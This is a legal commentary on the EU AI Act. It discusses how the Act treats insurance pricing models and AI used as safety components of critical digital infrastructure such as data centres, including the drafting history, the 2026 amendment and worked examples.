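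Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation for nearly all of Annex III, but not for critical infrastructure. The woman could ask the insurer what role the model played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act gives no threshold. A refusal of cover would probably qualify, but an extra €8 a month might not.

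### Insurance AI outside the entry

Car insurance pricing, claims handling and separate fraud detection are still subject to other law. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains to national supervisors how existing insurance rules apply to AI that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, without adding new requirements. Those rules come mainly from Solvency II, the Insurance Distribution Directive and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs financial firms' IT risks.

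EIOPA expects insurers first to assess how much each system could affect customers and the company. The criteria include the sensitivity of the data, the number of customers, the system's autonomy, and whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. Insurers then choose proportionate measures on fairness, data, records, explainability, human oversight and security. Many of these measures resemble the Act's high-risk requirements, but insurers have far more freedom to decide how much is enough.

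A customer affected by a car insurance model can still expect some protection. EIOPA wants insurers to explain, on request and in plain language, how AI influenced a decision that materially affects the customer, and to make reasonable efforts to remove unlawful stand-ins for protected characteristics. It cites earlier Commission guidance on sex discrimination, under which a car insurer may charge more for powerful engines, even though men drive more of them, but may not set prices by the driver's height or weight.

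The opinion also limits what insurers would gain if GLMs fell outside the AI Act. Insurance law requires adequate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI. Insurers would avoid the Act's registration and rights assessment, but they would still have to control the quality of their models and data.

In EIOPA's latest survey (EIOPA, 2026), nearly two-thirds of 347 insurers in 25 countries already use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, though most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that about another 23% plan to adopt it within three years. Some 64% of the uses are internal, such as extracting data from medical reports, and 36% are for customers, such as chatbots. About half of the insurers have a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023.

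These figures do not show how many insurers have systems under point 5(c), because the survey did not cover the older kinds of machine learning that insurers use for pricing. But the internal uses include underwriting assistants, and an assistant that evaluates individual applicants for life or health cover meets the conditions of point 5(c), as the woman's pricing model does.

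## Critical digital infrastructure: the drafting, the final text and what it covers

The Commission's 2021 proposal included critical infrastructure in the high-risk list, covering AI safety components for running road traffic and for supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The Council added digital infrastructure to this group, first in very broad terms and then in much narrower ones.

| Stage | Digital infrastructure on the list |
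|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Point 2(aa): systems "to control or as safety components of digital infrastructure" |
| Third Czech draft, September 2022 | Point 2(aa): now "critical digital infrastructure" |
| Fourth Czech draft, October 2022 | Merged into point 2(a): safety components only |
| General approach, December 2022 | Point 2(a): unchanged |
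| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Safety components of critical digital infrastructure, grouped with water, gas, heating and electricity |
| Final Act, 2024 | Point 2: same use as in the general approach |

### How the entry shrank

The Slovenian entry on digital infrastructure in the Council of the EU's first compromise text was broader than the Commission's entry on roads and utilities, which covered only safety components. Under the Slovenian entry, a system that ran digital infrastructure would have been high-risk even if it was not a safety component. The entry also lacked the word "critical", although the heading above it used the term.

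The same draft's entry on emissions and pollution was probably gone by September 2022, because its removal is not among the later changes to Annex III listed in the Council of the EU's October cover note.

The word "critical" appears in the third Czech draft (Council of the European Union, 2022). The words "to control" were gone by October at the latest, when the presidency merged the digital entry into point 2(a). The October note recording the merger gives no reason for it.

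Deleting "to control" mattered more than adding "critical". With those words, the entry would have classed as high-risk any AI that decides which server answers a request, moves work between data centres or reroutes phone calls around a broken cable. Cloud and telecoms companies routinely automate these jobs. Adding "critical" excluded smaller systems, such as a law firm's server room or a school's network.

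Parliament agreed with the Council on digital infrastructure but wanted to add rail and air traffic, unless other EU law already regulated the systems. It also wanted systems under point 2 to count as high-risk if they posed a significant risk to the environment, which would have revived part of the Slovenian idea. The trilogue negotiators adopted neither proposal.

### Reasons borrowed from roads and utilities

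In recital 34 of its general approach, the Council of the EU justified point 2 on the grounds that a failure could threaten life and health "at large scale" and appreciably disrupt social and economic activities. The Commission wrote this justification in 2021 for roads and utilities, and the Council added digital infrastructure to it. The recital remains almost unchanged as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*.

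The borrowed reasoning only partly fits digital infrastructure. A contaminated water supply can poison thousands of people directly, while a data centre fire rarely endangers anyone outside the building. Digital infrastructure failures harm the public mainly by interrupting services, so that, for example, a hospital cannot open its records or an emergency call does not connect. When fire destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg in March 2021, nobody was hurt, but a very large number of websites went offline.

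The Council nevertheless defined safety components by physical protection. The entry therefore mostly covers disruption that begins with physical damage, as the disruption in Strasbourg did. Like the insurance entry, it had no impact assessment that might have revealed this mismatch.

### Which operators count

Recital 55 refers to the services in point 8 of the Annex to Directive (EU) 2022/2557 on critical entities. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission lists them as follows:

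- internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other
- domain name system (DNS) services, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, except root name servers
- registries for top-level domains such as .de or .eu
- cloud computing
- data centres
- content delivery networks, which store copies of content close to users
- trust services, such as electronic signatures
- publicly available electronic communications services
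- public electronic communications networks

The directive also required member states to designate critical entities by July 2026. These are operators whose failure would significantly disrupt an essential service. The European Commission considers that point 2 applies only to systems for designated entities. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system is outside the entry if an operator without that status uses it.

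The Act gives this reading limited support. It uses the directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers any facility, network or system necessary for an essential service and does not mention designation. One of the directive's criteria for designating an operator is the location of its critical infrastructure, so infrastructure can evidently be critical before its operator is designated.

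Providers may also struggle to classify their systems. A system's class depends on the purpose its provider intends, but the provider may not know which customers have been designated, because operators can keep this confidential. The European Commission replies that providers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and that a designated operator can demand compliance in its contract without disclosing its status. That may work for large customers, but a provider could then learn from a procurement document that its system is high-risk.

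The Commission's reading has the advantage of giving operators a clear answer and keeping small hosting companies out. It also makes designation more important in this sector, where it otherwise matters little because the directive exempts digital operators from most of the duties it imposes.

### What makes a component a safety component

Under recital 55, a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure or the health and safety of people and property, but the infrastructure can function without it. A smoke detector in a server room is an example, since the servers run without it. Components used solely for cybersecurity do not qualify.

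The European Commission recognises six protective functions:

- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detecting a need for maintenance that would lead to such harm if ignored
- preventing the harm
- controlling or limiting it
- mitigating its consequences
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

The entry does not cover systems that only inform, organise or optimise. The European Commission would also consider whether a backup system could prevent the damage anyway.

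The Commission inconsistently applies the condition that the infrastructure can function without the component. In its view, the entry covers an AI system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges, and it notes that the bridge can be managed without the system, as with an emergency button. Yet it excludes a traffic analysis platform partly because traffic systems can function without it. The examples make more sense if the question is whether the infrastructure can run *safely* without the component, but recital 55 is not worded that way.

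### The 2026 definition

The original Article 3(14) defined a safety component as a component that fulfilled a safety function for a product or AI system, or one whose failure or malfunction endangered the health and safety of persons or property. The Act did not explain what a safety function was.

The European Union's 2026 amendment kept both alternatives and defined the first. A component now fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The legislators thought the old wording was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk.

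They also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Under paragraph 1a, a system is not a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, which are still safety components.

For digital infrastructure, paragraph 1a mostly confirms what the Commission had already proposed in May. Paragraph 1b is harder to reconcile with the Commission's draft, which accepts a safety component only if it performs one of the six protective functions. The amended Act states expressly that a component also qualifies if its failure would be dangerous.

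An AI system that routes calls in a public phone network is meant to connect calls, but if it fails, people may be unable to reach an ambulance. Read literally, paragraph 1b could make it a safety component. Recital 55 suggests that it isn't one, because the recital requires direct protection, but a recital cannot override an article. A court would probably look for a closer link between the failure and the harm, since otherwise much ordinary network software would be high-risk. The final guidelines should address this.

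### One data centre, four systems

Suppose a member state has designated the operator of a cloud data centre as a critical entity, and the operator uses AI for four tasks.

| Task | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the fire alarm | Yes | It directly protects people and the building |
| Controlling the cooling | Unclear | It depends on what a failure could damage |
| Balancing network traffic | No | It improves the service |
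| Detecting hackers | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

Fire alarm control is the clearest case. Recital 55 mentions it, and it is the only digital system the European Commission gives as an example of high risk. The Commission adds that the Article 6(3) exemption cannot apply, because the system prevents damage to the building and injuries to people. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for critical infrastructure in general, because direct protection goes beyond the minor tasks the exemption was meant for.

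A camera that recognises smoke and only alerts a guard is harder to classify. Although detecting danger is the first of the European Commission's six functions, its help-desk page *Critical Infrastructure* excludes patrol robots in heating plants from the entry because they can detect problems but cannot intervene. The page is no clearer about electricity grids, where it includes a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions but excludes a very similar one whose results a human operator checks.

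**Cooling control** does not appear as an example in either source. Google has let AI control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, mainly to save energy. Saving energy is optimisation, which suggests that such a system is not high-risk. A data centre also cannot function for long without cooling, so under recital 55 the system that controls the cooling does not look like a safety component.

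Whether the cooling system is high-risk could depend on the consequences of a failure. If the AI system turns the cooling down too far and a separate device switches the servers off before they overheat, customers lose service but there is no fire. The European Commission excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines partly because independent safety systems remain in place, and the same reasoning would exclude this cooling system. If there is no other safeguard against a fire, the system is probably high-risk under paragraph 1b.

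An intermediate case is a failure that ruins servers without endangering anyone. Paragraph 1b mentions health and safety but not property, while the definition in Article 3(14) mentions property as well. An operator that wants to stay outside the entry would do well to install and document an independent cut-off.

**Traffic balancing** sends each request to a server with spare capacity. The European Commission excludes systems that optimise a network or predict its load, because they have no direct safety function. The Slovenian draft would have covered traffic balancing, because the system controls part of the digital infrastructure.

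**Intrusion detection** is outside the entry if it only looks for hackers. The European Commission gives the detection of unauthorised access as an example of a purely cybersecurity purpose. The system must be used "solely" for cybersecurity, and one that also monitored the fire alarm for malfunctions would have a safety function as well.

It is less certain whether systems that detect physical intruders at a data centre are high-risk. The European Commission treats cameras, radar and drones that guard the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk, and guarding a data centre seems no different. But its draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, which is hard to reconcile with that treatment because preventing such damage is what a perimeter camera is for.

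### Does the entry miss the main risks?

Of the four systems, the traffic balancer could probably disrupt the most people, and it is not high-risk. In October 2025 a fault in the software that automatically manages DNS records for one of Amazon's cloud services disrupted online services around the world for hours. An AI system doing the same job in a designated European data centre would probably have been outside point 2, because the fault caused no physical damage.

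The Commission accepts this result for other infrastructure too. Its help-desk page gives the example of a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply, but does not consider the system high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm. That is hard to reconcile with recital 55, which gives disruption as one of the reasons for the entry.

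The usual reply is that other EU law deals with outages and cyberattacks. The NIS2 Directive, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires cloud providers, data centre operators and other digital companies to manage risks to their networks and systems, including through incident handling, backups, business continuity and supply chain security. These companies must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

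This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, which NIS2 addresses directly. Security teams also need to update their tools quickly, and the AI Act's documentation and assessment duties could slow those updates. Excluding cybersecurity tools therefore probably does more good than harm.

It is less convincing for outages that an AI system causes by itself. NIS2 makes the operator responsible for keeping the service running, but does not require the system's developer to test its training data, document its limits or design it for human oversight. An operator may demand all this from its supplier as part of managing risk, but the AI Act would require it of the supplier of any high-risk system.

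Restoring the words "to control" would close this gap, but it would also make routine network automation high-risk in every designated company. A narrower entry for systems that can shut down an essential service without human approval would fit recital 55 better, but none of the drafts contained one.

### Lighter duties

Providers of systems under point 2 must meet the same technical requirements as other providers of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027. Three articles then give point 2 special treatment:

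- **Article 27:** deployers do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, even if they are public bodies.
- **Article 49:** providers register the system at national level instead of in the EU database, and public authorities that use it do not have to register their use.
- **Article 86:** people affected by a decision have no right to an explanation under the Act.

The first and third exceptions make sense for a fire alarm, which makes no decisions about individuals. The reason for them is less clear for perimeter cameras that flag people as suspicious, although data protection law still applies to such cameras.

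The registration rule is presumably about security, since a public list of the systems that protect data centres could help an attacker. In October 2022 the Council of the EU had exempted critical infrastructure from the EU database, and the final Act added the national registration. But Article 49 also requires a provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exemption to register its system in the EU database, with no exception for point 2. Under this wording, details of a less risky system could be public while those of a riskier one are not. The 2026 amendment did not change this.

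National authorities also remain the supervisors of systems under point 2. The amendment made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, but it excluded those under point 2. If a cloud company used its own model to control fire alarms, a national authority would supervise the system.

The rules are stricter in one respect, incident reporting. The Act counts a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure as a serious incident, even if nobody is hurt. A provider whose high-risk system causes such a disruption must report it within two days. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law are largely exempt.
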